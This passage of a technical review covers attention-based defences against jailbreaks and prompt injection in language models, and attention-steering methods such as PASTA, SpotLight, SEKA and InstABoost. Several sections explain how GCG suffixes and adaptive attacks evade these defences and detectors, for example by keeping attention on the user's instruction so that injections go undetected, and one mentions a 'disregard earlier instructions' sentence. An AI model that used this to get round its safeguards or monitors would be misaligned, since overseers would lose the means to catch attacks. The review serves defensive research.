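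They compared sharpening with two defences that alter the prompt. Token Highlighter, an earlier method by the same three researchers, looks for the tokens that most increase the likelihood of an affirmative opening to the response. It then shrinks the embeddings of those tokens, the vectors that enter the model's first layer (*Computational Safety for Generative AI*, 2025). In this test it halved the embeddings of the top 25% of tokens. SmoothLLM makes random character changes to 20 copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses.

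| Defence | Attack success, Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma2 9B | Average success | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.15% |
| Attention Sharpening | 75% | 53% | 47% | 28% | 51% | 80.72% |
| Token Highlighter | 76% | 64% | 28% | 25% | 48% | 82.91% |
| SmoothLLM | 64% | 26% | 9% | 17% | 29% | 66.06% |

On average, sharpening did slightly worse than Token Highlighter on both measures, but it needs fewer computing resources than Token Highlighter or SmoothLLM. Token Highlighter has to compute gradients, which roughly doubles the memory needed, and SmoothLLM has to run the model 20 times.

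SmoothLLM stopped the most attacks but lost 17 points of win rate. Hu and colleagues meant to compare the defences at similar attack success rates, but even the mildest SmoothLLM setting they tried was much stronger than sharpening. A milder setting might have done less damage to ordinary answers.

The undefended rate is 100% only because the test set excludes prompts that had failed. The models generated text with some randomness, so a few of the remaining prompts would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence. Running the undefended model again would show how much of the fall to 51% comes from sharpening.

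### Why sharpening might work

Sharpening attention gives more weight to the tokens that already have the highest logits, and in a successful jailbreak these may well belong to the jailbreak text. Hu and colleagues expect the defence to work whether attention concentrates on the harmful request or on the jailbreak text, because the model will either recognise the harm or lose track of the request. Attacks would succeed less often in both cases, so a lower success rate can't show whether this explanation is right.

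The two cases should produce different failures, though, with refusals when the model attends more to the request and irrelevant answers when it attends more to the jailbreak text. Researchers could sort failed attacks into refusals and irrelevant answers, then check whether each failure matches the shift in attention for that prompt. If refusals often came with less attention to the request, the explanation would be wrong.

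Another test would be to raise the temperature above 1, which spreads attention more evenly. If this stopped just as many attacks, the likely reason would be that almost any disturbance breaks optimised jailbreaks.

Sharpening might also work partly by switching off heads with strong attention sinks. In Hu and colleagues' notation, the prompt includes the chat template tokens, so sharpening may also apply to a sink at the start marker. Suppose a head divides its attention on the prompt between a sink (80%), the jailbreak text (15%) and the request (5%), each treated as a single token. At a temperature of 0.4, the sink would get 98.4%, the jailbreak text 1.5% and the request 0.1%, so the head would pass on very little from either text.

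Hu and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which they used GCG to optimise suffixes against the defended models. The average attack success rate was 42% with no defence, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the improvement came from models that were easy to attack. At the lower temperature, the rate fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen2.5, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama 3.1.

The milder setting therefore stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the stronger one does more harm to ordinary answers. The test also used only GCG, and an attacker could add an attention term to the objective.

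### Suppressing the strongest links to the template tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence on their finding that GCG suffixes work by dominating the template tokens just before the answer. Each token of the user's input contributes to these template tokens in each head. Their method, hijacking suppression, scales the 1% of these contributions with the largest attention weights down to a tenth of their size. It doesn't require identifying which tokens belong to a suffix, so it can run on every prompt.

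| Model | GCG success, before → after | AlpacaEval win rate, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The losses on both general tests are about 2 points or less.

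The starting rate of 60% again results from how the researchers chose the test prompts. For each model, they chose 1,500 prompts, of which 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. The share of original successes that survived the defence is more useful, and it was at most 16% in Gemma2, 27% in Qwen2.5 and 39% in Llama 3.1. The models always picked the most likely next token, so random variation between runs can't explain the fall, although it might explain the one in the sharpening test.

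The result helps to interpret the knockout experiments, in which blocking the suffix also increased attention to the request. Hijacking suppression acts after the softmax, so it leaves the other weights in the head unchanged. When it stops a jailbreak, the reason can't be extra attention to the request in that head. This is better evidence than the knockouts that the suffix's own contributions keep the model from refusing, although some of the suppressed 1% may come from the request.

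Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence only against suffixes made in advance, not against adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a suffix that spreads its influence over many moderately strong links, most of which would fall outside the top 1%. The defence may also be less effective against handwritten jailbreaks, which dominate the template tokens much less than GCG suffixes do.

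### Learning which heads to adjust

A newer defence uses training to decide where to intervene. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave the model's own parameters unchanged, unlike training that spreads refusal across more heads. They learn a small rule for each head that multiplies its output by a factor α:

α = exp(λ · g(q · w / √d + b))

Here q is the head's query for the current token, rescaled to a standard size, and d is its length. Training sets w and b. The function g is fixed and nonlinear, and λ controls how strong the adjustment can be. Multiplying a head's output by α has the same effect as multiplying all its attention weights by α. The head still attends to the same tokens in the same proportions, but it has more influence if α is above 1 and less if α is below 1.

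Training also selects which heads to adjust (about 20% in the main version). The adjustment applies only while the model processes the prompt, and affects the answer through the keys and values stored at that stage.

Training with AttentionSwitch on just 60 harmful and 60 harmless prompts raised the share of attacks that the model rejected from 87% to 99% in Llama 3.1, from 62% to 99% in a DeepSeek model, from 43% to 97% in OpenChat 3.5 and from 78% to 100% in Vicuna. The test used 2,115 new prompts from nine types of attack, six of which were absent from training. Models given standard fine-tuning on the same data also rejected nearly all attacks, but they answered only 10% to 24% of ordinary requests, compared with 94% to 98% for models trained with AttentionSwitch.

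The main drawback was that the models refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 7.6% to 14.0% in Llama 3.1 and by about 4 percentage points in each of the other models. In describing the attacker, Obidov and colleagues assume knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters but don't mention the learned scaling rules. A full adaptive test would also optimise attacks against those rules.

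### Detecting prompt injection

A defence can also use attention to detect an attack without changing the model's computation. The best-known detector targets prompt injections, such as an instruction to call a product terrible, placed in one of the reviews a model is summarising. Safety training offers little protection against such injections because neither the user's instruction nor the injected one is harmful in itself.

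Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that during an injection, some heads shift attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. To find these heads, they asked GPT-4 for 30 random sentences and made a second version of each by adding a simple command to ignore the user's instruction. They then measured how much attention the last input token gave to the user's instruction in each version. A head qualifies if:

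(μ_clean − 4σ_clean) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the attention mass on the instruction. The rule selects heads in which this mass differs widely between clean and attacked sentences, relative to its spread. In Llama 3 8B, only about 3 of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) qualify. The focus score is the average attention mass on the instruction in these heads. The detector flags an input if its score falls below a threshold.

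The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean input. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, deepset. On deepset, its score for Llama 3 fell from 0.99 to 0.82 when it used all the heads instead of only the selected ones.

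A detector with a high AUROC can still fail in practice if its threshold is badly chosen. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao et al., 2025) tested Attention Tracker on a new benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The detector ranked every attack as more suspicious than every clean input, for an AUROC of 1.00, yet it missed 69% of the attacks. Some threshold would have separated the two groups, but the one the detector used was too lenient for this kind of text.

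Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a similar trade-off in emails that tried to make an assistant leak private information. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, they tested the tracker on the open model Gemma 2 9B because using Gemini would have taken too much computation. The tracker caught 87% of the injections from one automated attack and 69% from another, but it also wrongly flagged 10% of harmless emails. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier, had high detection rates and no false positives.

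### Longer inputs and AI agents

Attention Tracker does much worse when the model is an agent that reads long outputs from other software. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, retested it on the same five models after fixing a bug that had misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data in some of them. They also introduced AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight:

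weight of head = (μ_attack − μ_clean) / (v_attack + v_clean)

Here μ is the mean share of the head's attention that goes to the instruction, counting only attention on the instruction and the data, and v is the variance of that share. The full formula also has a small smoothing term. The table gives each detector's average AUROC when the researchers prepared it with Hung and colleagues' artificial sentences or with examples from the benchmark.

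| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, artificial sentences | AttnDA, artificial sentences | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short messages) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (agents using tools) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

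Attention Tracker's original result on deepset holds up, but its performance on AgentDojo is close to chance. Part of the problem is that AgentDojo's tool outputs are much longer than deepset's messages. In addition, about 42% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B gave the instruction a larger share of attention during AgentDojo attacks. Attention Tracker ignores these heads because it detects only drops, whereas AttnDA can use changes in either direction.

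AttnDA's score of 0.94 on AgentDojo is a rough estimate because the dataset has only 51 examples. The score also depends on training with AgentDojo examples. When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on any of the other benchmarks, it scored at most 0.65 on AgentDojo. Attention still seems to transfer between settings better than some other internal signals. Averaged over all pairs of different benchmarks, AttnDA scored 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75, while a classifier trained on the model's last hidden states scored 0.58.

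Computing the focus score can take a lot of memory, although Hung and colleagues describe it as adding almost no overhead because the model computes its attention weights anyway. The standard way to read those weights stores a complete attention map for every head. In Kawasaki and Lee's measurements, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. A version that kept only the last token's weights would need much less memory.

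### Attacks that evade the detector

Jia and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on Attention Tracker, using GCG to optimise for both a high focus score and the attacker's chosen answer. (They write that the attack minimises the focus score, but their formula has a minus sign, so the attack raises the score, as evasion requires.) When they optimised only the text leading into the injected instruction, the detector missed 66% of attacks on one benchmark and 100% on the other. When they optimised the injected instruction as well, it missed 96% and 100%. The tests were small and used a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the effect is very large.

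Every attack that evaded the detector also made the model give the attacker's answer. An injection can therefore succeed while the user's instruction keeps enough attention in the monitored heads to avoid detection. Lost attention in those heads is a common sign of prompt injection, but it doesn't seem necessary for an injection to succeed.

Detectors could instead rely on heads that keep working during an attack. Yin and colleagues built a jailbreak detector on heads that still push the model towards refusal during a jailbreak, and report that it is robust to adversarial attacks. *BASIS* (2026) describes another prompt injection detector based on attention, and tests it against versions of GCG and AutoDAN designed to evade detection while still making the injection work.

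Some attention-based defences may be harder to evade. *AttnTrace* (2025) traces a model's output back to the passages that influenced it by measuring the output's attention to each passage. The paper's adaptive attack was designed to reduce attention to the injected text while still producing the attacker's answer, but the optimiser had difficulty reducing it enough to prevent tracing. This may be because injected text needs some attention to have any effect, whereas an attack can still work when attention stays on the user's instruction.

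An optimiser's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence is robust, because a different attack may still succeed. Shi and colleagues tested spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. One automated attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 18% of the time against this defence, and 82% of the time after they adapted the attack to it.

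## Emphasising a chosen span by reweighting attention

Attention steering lets a user mark part of the prompt, such as an instruction at the end of a long document, to give it more influence while the model runs. The model's parameters stay the same. The main difficulty is shifting enough attention to change the model's behaviour without making it neglect the rest of the prompt.

### PASTA

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced an early method of this kind for language models, called PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach). In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight on every token outside the marked span by a small factor α. It then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one again:

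new a_ij = a_ij / C_i, if token j is in the span

new a_ij = α × a_ij / C_i, if it is not

Here C_i = m + α(1 − m), where m is the span's original attention mass. The researchers set α to 0.01 in their main experiments. A span that had 10% of the attention then gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or 91.7%. By the odds rule, this reweighting is the same as adding ln 100 (about 4.6) to the logit of every token in the span.

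PASTA treats an attention sink like any other token outside the span. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the sink, 5% to the marked instruction and 15% to other text, steering changes these shares to 13%, 84% and 3%. The head was adding very little to the residual stream, and now it adds mostly information from the instruction. This may help in some heads and cause damage in others, so the choice of heads matters.

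### Choosing heads by trial

Zhang and colleagues chose which heads to steer through a process they call model profiling. For each of four tasks, they steered one head at a time on 1,000 training examples and ranked the heads by the model's score. They kept the heads that ranked in the top k on every task.

In LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model with 1,024 heads, setting k to 300, 400 or 500 left 25, 53 or 86 heads. If the four rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 8, 24 or 58. The rankings therefore agree to some extent on which heads are useful, but many heads in the largest set could be there by chance. Three of the four tasks also use the same collection of biographies, which may explain some of the agreement.

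Testing every head on every example takes about 4 million model runs. A smaller search may be enough, since on one task, ranking heads with 200 examples instead of 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 86.8% to 84.2%.

On that task, which asks for a person's occupation in JSON (a structured data format), steering all the heads gave worse results than not steering. Zhang and colleagues think steering every head amplifies the marked text and weakens other information the model needs. When they steered more of the selected heads, the model produced valid JSON more often, but beyond some point it named the right occupation less often. This failure, called over-focus, occurs when the model attends so strongly to an instruction that it neglects the rest of the input. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

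### What PASTA achieved

The other three tasks were replacing "he" and "she" with "they", predicting someone's occupation from a biography, and accepting a new fact that contradicts what the model learned in training. The table shows LLaMA-7B's average score over all four.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.3 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 73.5 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other three tasks | 85.9 |
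| PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks | 95.5 |

These results are mainly of historical interest, because LLaMA-7B had no training in following instructions. When Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, they left out the JSON task because newer models do it almost perfectly. They also point out a flaw in the original pronoun score, which counts an empty answer as a perfect conversion because it contains no "he" or "she".

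PASTA also caused some over-focus that the averages don't show. With heads chosen on the other tasks, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 88% of the time, up from 60%, but gave the right occupation 49% of the time, down from 55%. In GPT-J, another early model, PASTA raised valid JSON from 29% to 92% but lowered correct answers from 25% to 19%, even though the JSON task was among those used to choose the heads. With heads chosen for that task alone, GPT-J answered correctly 79% of the time. A set of heads that works well on average can therefore be a poor choice for a particular instruction.

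Zhang and colleagues also tried the heads chosen for LLaMA-7B on Vicuna 7B, a chat model built from it, and concluded that there was no need to search again, but their JSON results are less encouraging. The heads chosen on all four tasks left valid JSON almost unchanged, at 66%, and reduced correct answers from 62% to 56%. LLaMA-7B's best heads for the JSON task raised correct answers to 87%, but a new search on Vicuna raised them to 95%.

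### SpotLight

SpotLight doesn't need a search for heads. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, apply it in every head of every layer, but only where the marked span's share of attention is below a target. In those cases, it adds a bias to the logit of each token in the span:

bias = ln(target share / current share)

This multiplies the span's exponentiated logits by the ratio of the target share to the current share. If the span has 10% of the attention and the target is 30%, the factor is 3. The rest of the text keeps its weight of 0.9 before normalisation, so the span's new share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Reaching 30% would take a factor of 3.86, because the odds have to rise from 1/9 to 3/7.

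Venkateswaran and Contractor derive the same result in an appendix:

new share = target / (1 + target − current share)

When SpotLight raises attention, the new share therefore always falls somewhat short of the target. The shortfall hardly matters in the main experiments, where the target is 10% and the new share is at least 9.1%.

The next table compares the two methods within a single head.

| Span's original share | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, 10% target | SpotLight, 30% target |
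|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 23.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 23.1% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 9.2% | 23.3% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 10% | 25% |
| 40% | 98.5% | 40% | 40% |

SpotLight changes attention much less than PASTA in heads that already attend to the span, but more in heads that almost ignore it, because its bias has no upper limit. It brings every head up to roughly the same minimum share of attention on the span, including heads that normally do something unrelated to instructions.

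This difference in strength may explain why the two papers differ on steering all heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering a single head or layer often did worse than no steering, while steering all heads worked best. PASTA can raise the span's share of a head's attention above 90%, whereas SpotLight with a 10% target never raises it above 10%. Running PASTA in all heads with a much milder factor would test this explanation.

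### SpotLight's experiments

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven instruction-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. ManyIFEval has ten such instructions per prompt. HotpotQA questions require facts from two of ten paragraphs. The researchers marked the two facts that contain the answer. The table gives averages over the seven models.

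| Test | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions followed | 43% | 44% | 51% |
| ManyIFEval, all instructions followed | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| HotpotQA, exact answer | 50% | 52% | 55% |

SpotLight improved all seven models on each test. The comparison with PASTA is less certain, because the researchers used PASTA to steer 75 heads in every model. That is about 7% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.5% of the 5,120 in the 70B version, so PASTA may have been too weak in the larger models.

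The IFEval baselines also look low. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B followed all the instructions in only 45% of prompts, 3 points more than the 8B model. The researchers used another model to rewrite the prompts so that the instructions were separate from the task, which may have affected the scores. The HotpotQA gain depends on someone already knowing where the answer is, so it shows that steering can direct a model to the right facts, but not that steering helps find them.

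In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the instructions at every turn also reduced the decline, from about 20% to 5%, without access to the model's internals. Adding SpotLight to repetition improved results further.

SpotLight was also used to emphasise a system prompt that told the models to refuse certain topics. On 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, it increased refusals by an average of 6.2%, and use of the exact refusal phrase in the system prompt by 9.7%. On 210 harmless requests designed to look harmful, the models answered slightly more often on average, although two answered less often. With PASTA, two models refused every harmless request. Higher SpotLight targets also made models refuse more of the harmless requests, so the target has to suit the task.

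Venkateswaran and Contractor report that biasing the logits worked better than scaling the attention weights directly, especially at high targets. They argue that scaling the weights disrupts the shape of the distribution. But multiplying a span's weights by a constant and renormalising gives the same result as adding a constant to its logits, so if both versions renormalised, the difference must come from something else, such as the span's final share of attention. In the example above, direct scaling can reach the full 30%, while SpotLight stops at 25%.

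### Why fast attention code gets in the way

A full table of attention weights has one entry for every pair of tokens, so a prompt of 4,362 tokens needs about 19 million entries per head. Storing the tables for a layer with 32 heads as 16-bit numbers takes about 1.2 gigabytes.

Most modern systems avoid this with fast attention code such as the algorithm in *FlashAttention* (2022). The algorithm splits the queries, keys and values into blocks, loads them into the chip's small, fast memory and computes attention one block at a time. It never writes the large tables of logits and weights to the GPU's main memory, as *FlashAttention-2* (2023) explains.

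The algorithm can do this because it keeps a running total of the softmax denominator. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.4, 2.7 and 1. If the first block contains the first two tokens, the running total is 10.1, and the output so far is the weighted average of their value vectors. When the third token arrives, the total becomes 11.1. The code multiplies the earlier output by 10.1/11.1 and adds the third token's value vector with a weight of 1/11.1. The result is the same as with the full table. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), computation still grows with the square of the input length, but memory grows only in proportion to the length.

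PASTA edits the finished table of attention weights, which this code never stores. In Li and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, with prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, PASTA increased the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and peak memory for a batch of ten prompts from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes.

The obstacle to using PASTA with fast attention code is its implementation more than its arithmetic. Its edit is equivalent to adding a fixed bias to the span's logits, so fast code that accepts such a bias could apply it block by block. SpotLight is harder to adapt because its bias depends on the span's current share of attention. The code would have to go through the blocks once to measure that share and again to apply the bias. In tests on two 8B models, the existing version of SpotLight increased running time by 3% to 33%, and its developers say it also uses more memory.

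### Editing keys instead of weights

SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), the method that Li and colleagues propose, changes the keys of the marked tokens before attention begins. Fast attention code can then run as usual. In its simplest form, the edit is:

new k = k + g × Pk

The matrix P keeps only the part of the key k that lies along certain learned directions, and g sets the strength of the edit. The edit multiplies that part by 1 + g and leaves the rest of the key unchanged. For a query q, this changes the attention logit by g × (q · Pk) / √d.

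To learn the directions, Li and colleagues used short artificial passages. They gave the model each passage once alone, once after a question it answers and once after an unrelated question, and recorded the keys of the words containing the answer. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the main directions shared by the keys from the first two cases. The full method adds a second set of directions, taken from the unrelated questions. SEKA edits only heads whose keys differ enough between the relevant and unrelated questions, most of them in the middle and later layers. Selecting these heads takes one or two minutes, compared with about two hours for PASTA's search.

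Unlike PASTA and SpotLight, SEKA doesn't guarantee that the marked span gets more attention. It increases attention only from queries that already match the key along the learned directions. For example, suppose a key is (3, 1), the learned direction is the first axis and g is 1, so SEKA changes the key to (6, 1). Its dot product with the query (1, 2) rises from 5 to 8, but its dot product with the query (−1, 2) falls from −1 to −4.

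This may be why the best setting for Gemma3 12B on the pronoun task had a negative g, which shrinks the part of the key that SEKA is meant to amplify. *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same with a related method. A user would have to find such settings by testing each model and task.

### SEKA's results

The table shows results for two of the five models that Li and colleagues tested. On the new facts task, a model succeeds if it gives the new fact a higher probability than the old one. The pronoun score also requires the model to preserve the rest of the text, which corrects the flaw in the original measure. The last column shows results with random directions instead of the learned ones in the selected heads.

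| Model and task | No steering | PASTA | SEKA | SEKA, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, new facts | 39.0 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, occupations | 76.1 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, pronouns | 98.0 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Gemma3 12B, new facts | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma3 12B, occupations | 91.3 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 91.8 |
| Gemma3 12B, pronouns | 93.9 | 68.5 | 97.7 | 47.3 |

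SEKA improved on the unsteered model in every row, while PASTA greatly lowered Gemma's pronoun score. PASTA's figures are its best from three ways of choosing attention heads, and results varied widely between them. On Qwen3 4B, for example, its pronoun score ranged from 47 to 96.

In Qwen3 8B, the random directions produced about 95% of SEKA's gain on new facts, so the learned directions added little there. Enlarging almost any part of a key may be enough to attract attention from queries that already match it. In Gemma3 12B, random directions produced only a third of the gain on new facts and halved the pronoun score, so learning the right directions mattered much more.

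SEKA added 0.03 seconds per prompt and 0.03 gigabytes of memory for the batch of ten. A variant, AdaSEKA, combines several sets of directions according to the prompt's last query. It requires less tuning but added 0.27 seconds and 15.6 gigabytes.

Li and colleagues also gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Models tend to miss answers in the middle of the list. Steering the middle passages helped models find those answers, and with a suitable number of steered heads, accuracy fell only slightly for answers at either end. Steering all the passages usually helped most at the beginning or end of the list, with smaller gains or even losses in the middle. Attention weights are relative, so increasing nearly all of them gives little emphasis to any one part.

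### Fluency and badly marked spans

Steering can raise a model's accuracy but make its writing worse. On the occupation task, Ge and colleagues found that SEKA raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 79.8% to 90.9%, but lowered its score for the variety of its word sequences from 4.64 to 3.68. An AI judge rated the steered text 3.15 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.28 without steering.

PRISM-Δ removes directions shared by relevant and unrelated questions, and steers each head in proportion to how much its keys differ between the two. Accuracy was 92.4%, and the variety score fell only to 4.13. PRISM-Δ also depended less than SEKA on the threshold for selecting heads. Its accuracy varied by 0.6 points over the tested range, while SEKA lost 3.1 points at the loosest threshold.

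These tests assume that someone has marked exactly the right text. When Ge and colleagues replaced 20% of the marked tokens with irrelevant ones, PRISM-Δ's accuracy fell to 89.8%. When a search program chose the span, accuracy was 90.9%, so the method kept most of its benefit despite moderate errors. Neither test covers a completely wrong span or one chosen by an attacker.

### Steering a driving model

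Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, tried attention steering on images. They used Alpamayo-R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that takes in camera video, writes out its reasoning and then plans the car's path. A separate program found the vehicle ahead, and they added a fixed bias of up to 4 to the attention logits of the image tokens showing it. A bias of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, roughly half of PASTA's factor.

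In 50 simulated lane-change scenes, a larger bias moved the planned path further. The largest bias, applied to the last eight layers, moved it by an average of 17 cm. In a test on five scenes, biasing the first eight layers moved the path by 2 cm, the last eight by 17 cm and all 36 by 68 cm. The model's planning is partly random, and changing the random seed alone moved the path by about 3.2 metres, so the researchers could detect the effect of steering only by comparing runs with the same seed.

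The written reasoning never changed. Prasad and colleagues checked each attention call and found that the bias had never reached the part of the model that produced this reasoning. The software applied the bias through the attention mask, but the fast attention code used there ran without an explicit mask, so only the path planner received the bias. Anyone who steers a model through similar software should therefore check that the edit takes effect before concluding that the model is robust to it.

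The path often shifted towards the marked vehicle, which could be dangerous if the car should be avoiding it. Prasad and colleagues don't claim that steering improved the driving. They also didn't try the same bias on an equal number of tokens showing something else, such as empty road, so the path may have moved because the bias disturbed the model rather than because the vehicle received more attention.

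## Adding a constant bias toward instructions

InstABoost (Instruction Attention Boosting) adds the same constant to the attention logit of every instruction token, in every head of every layer. Unlike PASTA, it doesn't need a search for suitable heads, and unlike SpotLight, it doesn't need to measure the marked span's share of attention before setting the bias. Guardieiro and colleagues introduced it in June 2025 and revised the paper in March 2026, adding a fuller theory and a comparison with PASTA and SpotLight.

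With InstABoost, the user places an instruction before the prompt and chooses a factor M. The method multiplies the instruction's attention weights by M and rescales all the weights to sum to one, which is the same as adding B = ln M to the instruction's attention logits. The researchers tuned M on held-out examples, trying values up to 20, so B was at most about 3.0.

With M at 20, an instruction that had 10% of a head's attention gets 69%, one that had 1% gets 16.8%, and one that had 0.1% gets 2%. Therefore, unlike SpotLight, InstABoost has little effect on heads that almost ignore the instruction.

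### Rules that compete for attention

The theory behind InstABoost treats following instructions as a simple kind of logic. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) represents a prompt as a list of known facts and if-then rules. In one example, from the video game Minecraft, a player can turn a sheep into wool, wool into string, and a log into a stick, then combine the string and stick into a fishing rod. A player who starts with a sheep and a log can make wool and a stick in the first step, string in the second and the rod in the third.

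A model reasons correctly if, at every step, it keeps all the facts it has, applies every rule whose conditions hold and adds nothing else. An attack has to break one of these requirements by making the model drop a fact, skip a rule or add a conclusion that doesn't follow.

Xue and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this reasoning, up to some maximum input length. Each rule is a single token. The attention logit is 0 for a rule whose conditions hold and strongly negative for any other rule, so the head divides its attention almost equally among the rules that apply. It then adds up their conclusions, and the feed-forward layer rounds the total for each fact to true if it is at least 2/3 and to false if it is at most 1/3. An attacker can cancel a conclusion by appending a token that adds a large negative number to that fact's total.

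### What a boost gains and costs

Guardieiro and colleagues extended this model by separating instructions from context. Suppose m instruction rules apply at some step and compete with k items from the context. (Here m is a number of rules, not an attention mass.) Without a boost, all of them get equal attention. With a boost, each rule gets e^B times as much attention as each context item, and the softmax denominator grows from m + k to m·e^B + k.

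The attacker's token is one of the competing items, so its weight shrinks as the denominator grows. To make the model forget a fact or accept a false one, the token must now be larger by this factor:

(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

With 2 instruction rules, 8 competing items and a boost of e^B = 5, the factor is 18/10, or 1.8. With 8 instruction rules and 2 competing items, it is 4.2, close to the maximum of 5. But with 2 instruction rules and 198 competing items, it is only 1.04, so the boost gives almost no protection in a long context. Every reasoning step adds an item to the context, which weakens the boost further. An attacker can also repeat adversarial tokens, because their effects add up.

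A boost also reduces the weight of context the model needs. Suppose the head multiplies each conclusion by 12 before adding it to the total. The next table continues the example with 2 instruction rules and 8 competing items, including a harmless rule from the user.

| Boost, e^B | Minimum attack size, relative to no boost | Contribution of the user's rule | Does the model apply the user's rule? |
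|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1.0 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.67 | Only just |
| 20 | 4.8 | 0.25 | No |

The strongest boost makes an attack almost five times harder, but it also makes the model ignore the user's rule, which is the simplest form of over-focus. If the bias B is large enough, instruction rules whose conditions don't hold can outscore context that applies.

Guardieiro and colleagues also prove that SpotLight suppresses useful context if its target is too high. In the example, this happens once the instructions have more than about 56% of the attention. InstABoost reaches the same limit at a boost of 5, which gives the instructions 10/18 (55.6%) of the attention. In this model, the damage depends on how much attention is left for the context, whichever method is used. The proof doesn't show that a constant bias is safer than SpotLight. The targets tested for SpotLight, 10%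 to 30%, are also well below the limit in this example.

### From the theory to trained models

Xue and colleagues tested their theory on small models that learned to reason from examples. They used the GPT-2 architecture with one layer, one attention head and no information about token positions, and trained it on random sets of 32 rules. Attacks designed from the theory made these models forget facts and skip rules, though the attacker had to repeat the adversarial tokens. The attack meant to force an arbitrary conclusion failed.

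They also used an optimiser to search for two adversarial tokens, with no information about how the theoretical attacks work. The tokens it found made the models skip a chosen rule nearly every time. In the models with 64 possible facts, the average attention on that rule fell from 0.29 to 0.16. The tokens drew attention away from the rule, whereas the theoretical attack cancels the rule's conclusion.

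These results support the theory for models very similar to the one it describes. A real chat model has hundreds of heads, spreads each instruction over many tokens, often gives most of its attention to a sink, and doesn't give equal logits to everything relevant. The optimised tokens could also be any vectors, while someone typing a prompt can use only those that correspond to real text.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. In a 12-layer GPT-2 trained on Minecraft recipes, successful GCG attacks cut attention to the suppressed rule from above 0.9 to about 0.3 in layers 6 to 8. Xue and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with only 15 prompts and a handwritten sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Attention to the rule fell in almost every layer (from 0.98 to 0.44 in layer 16). They didn't compare this sentence with harmless text of the same length, so part of the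 drop could be due to the extra text diluting attention.

Xue and colleagues call the link between their theory and large models "only correlational". The theory also covers only rules written in the prompt, so it can't predict whether a boosted instruction will override a refusal learned in safety training.

### Fifteen tasks on Llama 3 8B

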